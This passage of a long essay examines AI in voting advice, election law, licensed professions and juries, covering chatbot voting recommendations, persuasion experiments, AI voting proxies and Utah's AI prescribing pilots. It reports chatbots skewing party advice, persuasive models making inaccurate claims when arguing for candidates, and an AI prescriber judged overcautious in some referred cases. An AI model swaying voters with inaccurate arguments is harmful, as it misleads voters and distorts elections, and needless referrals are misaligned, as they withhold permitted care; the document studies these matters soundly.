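*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Users of the applications had 1.87 times the odds of voting compared with non-users. If 80% of non-users vote, about 88% of users would. Users also had 1.44 times the odds of changing their vote.

Most of the gap probably comes from who takes the test, since people who seek out a political questionnaire tend to be interested in politics already. In experiments that randomly assigned or encouraged people to use a tool, the odds ratio fell to 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for vote choice, neither statistically distinguishable from no effect. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) used the fact that Swiss cantons got a tool called smartvote at different times, and found no change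 in turnout. Voters picked more candidates from different parties, but no party seemed to gain.

A later, larger experiment mostly confirmed this. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, followed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France through the 2024 European elections and encouraged a random half of them to use a voting tool. It had no detectable effect on whether they voted, how often they switched parties or what they knew about politics.

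Frese and colleagues also compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's results with parties that narrowly came second. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting that person's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. They conclude that the tools help people find the party closest to them, as their makers intend. But a party that leads by a single point of agreement is hardly any closer to the user than the runner-up, so some of the extra votes must come from the ranking itself. A different formula or a few different statements could easily reverse such a close ranking.

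### Asking a chatbot instead

A chatbot can recommend a party without any fixed list of statements. Shortly before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The two parties were the far-right PVV, with about 30% of the recommendations, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

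The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the chatbots almost never ranked other parties first, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly. The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named the best-known party on that side. D66, a liberal party they seldom recommended, later won the most votes.

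StemWijzer and Kieskompas are an imperfect standard for judging chatbots, because their results often differed. Current chatbots may also do better than those of a year ago. But anyone can read StemWijzer's statements and complain about them, as Belgian and Dutch parties have done, whereas even the company that runs a chatbot can't see how it arrives at its advice.

American voters have also started asking AI models for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not. A voting advice application could not have helped Taylor, because it measures agreement on issues and her question was about how other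 people would vote. Such tactical advice is also risky, because if many thousands of voters hear from the same model that a candidate is viable, their votes may make that candidate viable.

No one yet knows how many people acted on such advice in November's midterms. In a poll reported in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would seek election information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. Among the younger group, 69% expected to rely on social media.

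There is a good case for letting chatbots advise voters. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* argues that older voting advice tools mainly attract educated people who follow politics, while a chatbot can start from whatever a person already knows. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to talk to a chatbot designed to give voting advice. The voters learned a lot about where the parties stood but did not take on a party affiliation as a result. So a chatbot can inform people without steering them much, at least when its designers want it to.

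### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Chatbots have more effect when instructed to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, about 2,300 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support. They estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

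Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3 percentage points more likely to choose her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gaps were 8 and 10 points for the two Canadian candidates, and 9 and 6 points for the two Polish ones. These figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so each chatbot's effect was smaller. Support for Mark Carney, for example, rose by 5 points during conversations with the pro-Carney chatbot.

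Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from their factual claims. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his support by about 7 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-wing candidate, although they had been instructed to stick to facts.

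In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a written message from the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to supply plenty of information increased persuasion much more, and so did training it to pick the replies most likely to change a person's mind. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

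With that training, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign doesn't need help from a leading AI company. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who began by disagreeing. AI has since proved more persuasive than skilled humans too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

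These experiments probably overstate what would happen in a real campaign. Nobody from the other side interrupted the participants, and they had agreed to talk politics with a machine, whereas most voters would close the chat window. Voters can also discount a source they distrust. ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Warnings did not help the people in Williams-Ceci's autocomplete experiments, perhaps because someone finishing a sentence doesn't feel that anybody is arguing with them. A voter who asks a trusted assistant for neutral advice may be in a similar position, but these studies did not test that.

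### Software that votes for you

An AI proxy predicts a person's vote or casts it for them. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing elected representatives with such proxies. Each citizen would choose what data to give a software agent, which would vote on every bill as it predicted the citizen would. The citizen could inspect and overrule its votes. We have representatives partly because nobody has time to read every bill, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

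Hidalgo later helped to test the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). The study trained six language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict choices they had not seen. The models did better than a party-line rule, under which a left-wing citizen supports everything the left-wing candidate proposes, so they had captured some of the ways people disagree with their own side. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of citizens also gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted than the sample alone, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) repeated this result.

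Other tests have had mixed results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But when Leah von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only basic facts about German voters, such as age, education and party leanings, it predicted their 2017 votes poorly, predicting too many for the Greens and the Left. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the two-hour interviews probably explain more of the difference, and few citizens would sit through one.

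AI proxies can be more or less accurate about individual votes than about the overall result. Suppose 10,000 people face a yes-or-no question, 5,200 would vote yes, and their proxies get each vote right 80% of the time.

- If the proxies misread 20% of each side, they cast 4,160 correct yes votes and 960 mistaken ones. Yes wins with 5,120, although 2,000 people had their votes cast the wrong way.
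- If the proxies misread 25% of yes voters and 15% of no voters, they cast 3,900 correct yes votes and 720 mistaken ones. Yes loses with 4,620.

Overall accuracy is almost the same in the two cases, but the result depends on whether the errors mostly help one side. That is likely when everyone's proxy runs on the same model, which one company could update overnight. Human voters have no such shared component.

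Some online organisations already allow software to vote. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, members hold digital tokens and vote in proportion to how many they own. The voting system checks only that the right digital key signed the vote, so a program can cast one as easily as a person can. Many token holders never vote, and others delegate their votes to someone more active. In 2025 the Near Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, said it was developing AI delegates to deal with low turnout. Because votes come from tokens, nobody there gains influence by copying the software. This avoids the problem of manufactured voters that companies caused in Newark, but it does so by letting people buy votes openly.

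### What election law can and cannot stop

The rules for public elections are much stricter. Germany's Federal Electoral Act requires people to vote personally and forbids a representative to vote for them. Voters who cannot read, or whose disability prevents them from voting alone, may have help, but only technical help in expressing a choice they have already made and stated. Help that replaces or changes the voter's decision is unlawful. Under this rule, an AI could presumably read the ballot aloud to a blind voter, but it could not choose the candidate.

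Britain and France let one person vote for another, so a vote is not strictly non-transferable there. But the proxy must be a voter too, which excludes software. British law also limits each proxy to voting for four people, no more than two of whom live in the country. Even if an AI model could qualify as a voter, letting it vote for a million people would defeat the purpose of that limit. In the United States, the Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or illiteracy get it from "a person of the voter's choice" other than their employer or union, and Congress plainly had a human in mind.

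Ballot secrecy is a further obstacle. It protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove to anyone how they voted. Whoever runs an AI proxy could find out how it votes. A good proxy would also need a detailed record of its owner's political opinions, which a government or an employer might want.

A voter who fills in a postal ballot at home by copying a chatbot's list breaks no law. People have long taken advice on how to vote from unions, priests, newspapers and spouses, and a ban on phones in polling booths would not stop anyone from memorising a few names. The Amsterdam court could make Uber show what its reviewers had done, but no court could make voters do the same without abolishing the secret ballot. Ballot secrecy therefore protects voters from coercion but also hides any rubber-stamping of an AI's choices.

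In practice, the law preserves the voter's chance to change their mind while marking the ballot. A voter who copies a list still has that chance, but one whose proxy votes automatically does not.

### Whether a prediction can count as a vote

Supporters of AI proxies can point to the people who don't vote. Swiss citizens face several rounds of referendums a year, and often fewer than half vote. Young and poor people vote less in most countries, so politicians have less reason to care about them. A proxy that is right four times out of five would represent an absent citizen better than no vote at all. It might also do better than a representative. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that American congressional staff are systematically wrong about what their constituents want.

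But predictions draw on what a person has thought and done before, and people break with their past in some of the most important votes. A lifelong conservative who decides that a conservative mayor is corrupt will vote against him, but her proxy, trained on her 30 years of support for conservatives, would probably vote to keep him. If elections exist partly to remove bad officials, proxies would fail when voters most needed them to work.

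People also form opinions while deciding. Someone who has to vote on a new road may talk to neighbours who live beside it and change their mind. A proxy can only guess how a conversation that never took place would have changed that person's view. Casting a vote also gives a person a share of responsibility for the result. A citizen whose software voted for a war could reasonably deny that responsibility because nobody had asked them.

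Hidalgo answers that citizens could always overrule their agents. But if a citizen did nothing, the agent's vote would count, whereas silence now counts for neither side. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited, and a citizen with hundreds of bills a year to check would probably change even less.

Perfect prediction would not give citizens full control either, because somebody still has to write the bills. A flawless proxy would accept the same take-it-or-leave-it offers as the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, while a representative can propose an amendment.

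The Brazilian results suggest a more modest use for the predictions, which improved estimates of what a population wants. A council could publish the predictions alongside a consultation to show what the people who didn't take part would probably have said. Councillors could then weigh the estimate like any other poll. A wrong prediction would mislead them, but it would not count as anyone's vote.

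## Licensed professions: who may diagnose, prescribe, advise and sign

In licensed professions, the name on a document may belong to someone who never looked at the case, even though licensing should make it relatively easy to find out whether a competent human made a decision. Doctors, unlike voters, must prove their competence. They have to pass years of examinations before they may prescribe, and each prescription carries the prescriber's name.

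### How a licence reserves an act

A licensing law starts with a definition of practice, which lists the acts that only licence holders may perform. Utah's definition of medicine includes diagnosing, treating and prescribing for any human disease. Anyone else who performs the listed acts faces a penalty. In California, practising medicine without a licence can lead to jail and a fine of up to $10,000.

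The signature then identifies who is responsible for a particular act. A pharmacist needs a licensed prescriber's authorization to dispense a prescription drug, and the patient can sue that prescriber or a board can revoke their license. Licensing combines an eligibility rule about who may be a doctor with a decision rule that a doctor must make the diagnosis.

Countries define the practice of law very differently. In most American states, including Ohio, a company whose software tells a tenant how to fight an eviction may be practising law without a licence. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, such as conducting litigation, and anyone may give ordinary legal advice.

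American engineers may put their seal only on work they prepared or supervised, which is an unusually direct rule against rubber-stamping. Boards discipline engineers who sell their seal to strangers, a practice known as plan stamping.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

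A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to exercise judgment, because an inspector can open an app and see whether it offers therapy. But it is hard to decide what counts as therapy. The makers of Ash, an app built for mental health support, stopped offering it in Illinois and complained that general chatbots remained available. Their complaint was reasonable, because someone who tells a general chatbot that they feel hopeless will get a reply a lot like counselling, even though nobody sells the product as therapy. The law may therefore remove specialised tools and leave people with ones that were not designed for mental health support.

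If a banned tool works, the ban also deprives people of its benefits. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is better evidence for supervised AI therapy than for an app used without supervision.

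### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

California chose to require human review in health insurance, where a licensed doctor's signature had already proved weak protection. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50.

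A reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks. That may be enough to check one blood test against one diagnosis, but not to read a cancer patient's history. At Cigna's pace, the reviewer would finish all 300 in six minutes. Doctors spent roughly 100 hours on the two months of denials. At 96 seconds each, the denials would have taken 8,000 hours, or 1,000 working days.

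Cigna answered that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it applied to routine, low-cost procedures after patients had already had them, so nobody went without care. The first point is a reasonable defence of using the software, since a computer can spot a mismatch without help if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses. But it does little to justify having a doctor sign the denials. The doctor added nothing to the computer's result except the medical authority the insurer needed to deny the claim, and patients who received a bill had no way of knowing this. Cigna expected only about 5% of them to appeal.

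California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Software may still approve a request by itself. It makes sense to focus reviewers' time on denials, since a wrongful denial usually hurts a patient more than a wrongful approval.

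The California law sets no minimum time for a review, but it lists what the doctor must consider, and a log showing 1.2 seconds per case would be very hard to reconcile with that list. The law is weaker against longer reviews, of up to a few minutes, in which a doctor may have opened the file and still done little more than agree.

### Italy's rule that human work must predominate

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which also reserves judicial decisions to magistrates, limits how lawyers, accountants, architects and members of other intellectual professions may use AI. Under Article 13, they may use it only for instrumental and supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must predominate in the service. They must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use.

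The law doesn't explain how to measure predominance. Suppose an AI drafts a 40-page contract in two minutes and a lawyer spends an hour correcting three clauses. The lawyer contributed nearly all the time but few of the words, and also most of the value if one of those clauses would have ruined the client. A rule based on proportions will become harder to satisfy as the software improves, even if the lawyer checks just as carefully. The duty to inform clients is more useful, because a client who knows what the AI did can question the fee.

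### Garfield, an AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised a law firm called Garfield to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charges as little as £2 for a letter chasing the debt and can prepare a claim for the small claims court.

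The regulator authorised a firm rather than the software itself. The firm's named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. The system may not propose case law, which AI is prone to invent, and it acts only with the client's approval. One of the founders, a former litigator, checked every output himself at first and planned to check only samples later.

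This permission is modest, since most of the work is repetitive and either side can bring a mistake before a judge. It may help people who would otherwise have no lawyer, because few solicitors can afford to chase a £900 invoice. But small creditors gain the most, while debtors will receive more claims and nobody has authorised an equally cheap firm to defend them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

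Utah has allowed AI to handle prescriptions, which the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes is not technically allowed under state and federal laws. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's AI policy office can suspend a rule for one named company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Pilots last up to 12 months and the office can extend them twice, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

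The first medical pilot, run by the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. A patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The AI then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs but cannot start a treatment, change one or prescribe controlled substances. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

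At first, a doctor has to approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, doctors will check only a sample. Under the original terms, the company could apply to loosen the initial requirement after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug. The state has since changed the threshold to 250 within each group of medicines.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor then reviewed those disputed cases and thought the extra information was unnecessary in most of them. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI was overcautious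 in 31% of the cases it left undecided.

For every 1,000 requests, the first doctor would have held back about 65 renewals that the AI recommended, while the AI would have referred to a doctor about 87 cases it could have handled. These figures are respectable, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and agreement with a doctor is not the same as a good result for the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that, about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefits.

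The company's response to the overcautious cases matters more than the averages. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called the caution welcome and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic charges for renewals, so it has a financial reason to reduce the caution sooner.

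### The doctors' objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it was live, and in April asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has developed side effects and whether the drug still works. It warned that a patient who keeps renewing without this review may spend years on an outdated treatment.

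The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also points out that the board's role is advisory. The state's answer covered only the first phase, but the board was worried about what came next. The two sides have since set up a working group.

The board was describing how doctors ought to renew prescriptions. Doctronic claims in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard list of questions. If so, the AI may ask patients more than many doctors do now. The board could reply that doctors should do better, but a new system should be compared with the care patients actually get. We would learn more from the pilot if the state also measured how often ordinary doctors' renewals go wrong.

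### Acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah went a step further and let an AI start a treatment. Patients of Nolla Health upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their medical history, and its AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes from a short list of creams and gels. It cannot treat children, pregnant women or severe cases. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes three stages of physician review:

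1. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The state's policy office requires two independent doctors to do so.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, has this stage ending at the 500th prescription, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about 500 further patients.
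3. After that, doctors check only a sample, which the office sets at no less than 10% a month, plus any case in which a patient is harmed.

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any condition that should make it stop. Whether it reaches 95% can depend on how agreement is counted. In the renewal pilot, which has its own benchmarks, the AI would have failed such a test if only the first doctor's opinion counted and passed if agreeing with either doctor was enough.

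The pilot is too new to have produced results, and 100 patients are too few to show much about rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 200 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 without one (0.995^100). The chance of getting through 500 would be about 8%, so the second stage is much more informative, but by then the patient may already be using the cream. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The risk seems acceptable for acne creams but would be much less so for heart drugs. Fadul already hopes to extend the service to 13-year-olds and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza.

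Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, warns of this kind of expansion, fearing that vendors will change a tool considerably once it is in use, without the scrutiny it received at the start. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Review is meant to become episodic, which is reasonable if the early reviews show that the doctors rarely help. But the doctors who remain will see fewer ordinary cases and may lose some of the skill they need to judge unusual ones.

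### Whose name is on the prescription

A doctor's name is on the prescription even when no doctor looks at the case. The policy office says that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every order, so that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed.

The contract for the renewal pilot, however, limits enforcement of these standards. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its conduct rules against a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. In engineering, lending out a seal on those terms would count as plan stamping.

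Patients can still sue, because the contract leaves their legal remedies intact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Participants must also carry insurance for AI errors or cover the cost themselves. But Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. No court has ruled on this, mostly because no one has brought a case.

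It was sensible not to punish doctors for prescriptions they never saw, but then their names shouldn't be on the prescriptions. If the state is satisfied that the AI can renew a blood pressure drug safely without a doctor, it could make the company the prescriber and hold it to a doctor's standard of care. Patients would then know whom to blame, and nobody would see a doctor's name on the label and assume that the doctor had approved the drug.

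### Whether licensing protects clients or incomes

Economists have long suspected that licensing mostly benefits licence holders. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earn about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Professionals also tend to run the boards that decide who may compete with them. In North Carolina, a state board made up mainly of dentists ordered beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks to stop whitening teeth. Most of the dentists who had complained were concerned about the kiosks' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law.

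All 11 people who signed the Utah board's letter are doctors or physician assistants. They are the people most likely to know how a prescription renewal goes wrong, even if a reader might discount their opinion because of their profession. We need evidence on whether relaxing such rules lowers prices and whether it harms patients.

Some of the best evidence on both concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training whom some American states allow to prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Kleiner and co-authors found in 2016 that this freedom cut the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, with no sign of harm in infant deaths or malpractice insurance costs. But David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that in emergency departments for military veterans, patients who saw a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor stayed longer, cost more to treat and had more avoidable hospital admissions.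 The gap was wider for complicated patients. Licensing has also sometimes saved lives. A study by Mark Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among mothers fell by about 7% when American states began to license midwives in the early 20th century.

Together these findings suggest that training matters a lot when a case is difficult or the unlicensed alternative is bad, but little for a healthy child's check-up. That supports Utah's decision to start with acne and renewals. The findings don't show how good the AI is, because nurse practitioners are trained humans who can lose their licences.

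The case for cheaper alternatives such as AI is strongest where people now get no professional help, since many of them would otherwise continue to go without. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have areas that are short of primary care doctors.

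AI also seems to be much cheaper. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, nearly ten times the price of an AI renewal. Nolla's earlier American plan, in which clinicians reviewed the treatment, cost $59 a month according to Athletech News, but that included the medication, so it can't be fairly compared with $4.99. Start-ups often set low prices to attract customers, and a pilot's price may not last.

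The best argument for licensing is that clients often can't tell good advice from bad, even afterwards. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing on the wrong drug may feel fine for years. The American company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which made it pay $193,000. The commission enforced consumer protection law only after people had paid for and relied on the company's documents, whereas a licensing system is supposed to test competence beforehand.

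That argument supports a test that machines could also take. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, said that the renewal pilot in effect gave a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet a common set of standards first, as doctors must. Utah's stages are an early version of such a test, although each company negotiates its own and other states may adopt easier ones to attract business. An AI licence would protect patients from incompetence better than the signature of a doctor who hasn't read what they are signing. When a diagnosis puts someone's life or liberty at stake, such as cancer or a psychiatric condition that justifies detention, there is still a good case for requiring a doctor who has examined the patient and could lose their career over a mistake.

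## Juries, arbitration and cases that leave the reserved forum

Patients in Utah can still pay a doctor to renew a prescription, but if most of them choose the $4 AI service, doctors will decide far fewer renewals. Courts have similarly been losing cases to quicker and cheaper alternatives for decades. The law still reserves verdicts for jurors and judgments for judges, but most disputes now end without a verdict or a judgment.

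### What a jury does

In a criminal trial, the judge explains the law and the jury decides whether the prosecution has proved its case. American juries also decide many civil claims. Jurors come from the general public and go home after hearing a case, so they have no career as jurors that the government could advance or threaten.

Juries in Britain and the United States usually announce a verdict without reasons, and courts are reluctant to ask for any. The law protects a jury's reasoning from inspection even more firmly than it protected Henry Wallace's. In 1670 a London court fined jurors who refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison instead of paying, and won a ruling that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. American courts still refuse to hear most testimony about what happened among jurors.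 In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court would not consider a juror's account of other jurors drinking and taking drugs during the trial.

This secrecy gives juries an unusual power. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so jurors can acquit someone they believe is guilty because they think the law or the prosecution is unjust. Lawyers call this jury nullification. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge had left him almost no legal defence. Juries have also convicted many people under unjust laws, despite the claim by campaigners at The Jury Alliance that "no jury will convict someone under an unjust law", and all-white juries in the American South acquitted white men who had murdered black people. Still, the argument about officials who can refuse also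 applies to courts, because a government that wants to imprison its critics has to persuade twelve strangers each time.

### Pleas and settlements

Very few American cases reach a jury. Of the 71,954 defendants whose federal criminal cases ended in the 2022 fiscal year, 89.5% pleaded guilty, 8.2% had their cases dismissed and 2.3% went to trial, some without a jury, according to the Pew Research Center. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. The number of trials also fell, even though courts disposed of far more cases in 2002.

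Defendants still have the right to a jury, but they often have good reason to give it up. Suppose a defendant has a 40% chance of conviction at trial and would then get five years. The expected sentence is two years, so a plea offer of one year looks attractive even to an innocent defendant. In the setter model, the prosecutor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a trial is the reversion point, which is what happens if the defendant refuses. The prosecutor can also make going to trial worse for the defendant by adding charges.

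Juries influence more cases than they decide, because lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they expect a jury would do. As trials become rarer, lawyers have fewer recent verdicts to go on. If they use an AI model's estimates to make up for this, settlements may reflect the model's predictions more than the decisions of real juries.

### The British government's plan to restrict juries

In England and Wales, the government recently tried openly to take cases away from juries because of a backlog in the Crown Court, where juries sit. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting there, and almost a third had waited a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

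Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommended in July 2025 that a judge and two magistrates, who are mostly unpaid volunteers without legal qualifications, should try cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. That December the government proposed instead that a judge should try such cases alone. A former Lord Chief Justice told MPs that the time saving would be "enormous" (Hansard, 2026). But the House of Commons Justice Committee concluded that ministers should have produced firmer evidence of the saving, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

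In January 2026 the government won a Commons vote on the principle of its jury trial changes (Solicitor News, *MPs reject bid to block jury trial changes*, 2026). On 4 October it announced that it would drop the plan and have judges sit alone only in long and technical fraud and financial cases.

Other parts of the Courts and Tribunals Bill would still move many cases away from juries. People charged with a mid-level offence such as theft can now insist on a jury. *Government's Criminal Court Reforms*, by the legal charity JUSTICE, says Leveson wanted to end this right only for offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less, while the bill would end it for every offence that can be tried in either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court. The bill would also let magistrates impose sentences of up to 18 or 24 months, instead of 12. The change would affect black defendants more than white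 defendants, since 26% of black defendants chose the Crown Court in 2022, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have 'far-reaching' effect on race relations* (2026).

The bill had its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December and was not yet law, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). It does not let machines decide verdicts. The government kept juries for the most serious cases and gave courts the final say over which other cases get one, and most of the public argument was about the part it dropped. But a later government with a longer queue of cases and an alternative cheaper than magistrates could use the same method.

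### A mock trial with three AI jurors

On 24 October 2025 the University of North Carolina held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which the law professor Joseph Kennedy based on one he had defended. Henry Justus, a black 17-year-old, had stood behind a younger white student while someone else demanded the boy's money. The jurors had to decide whether Justus had meant to help with the robbery or had merely been present.

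Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and the organisers fed the models a live transcript. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok said it was torn. After several rounds of argument, they unanimously acquitted Justus. Nordstrom reports in *The future of automated justice* that this took 13 minutes. In the real case, the judge had convicted quickly and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

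The trial was one case, with student actors and no known right answer, so it can't show that the models corrected a biased judge. The models also read the testimony without seeing the witnesses, and the case depended partly on how menacing a teenager had looked. Their verdict replaced a judge's rather than a jury's, because juvenile courts in North Carolina don't use juries.

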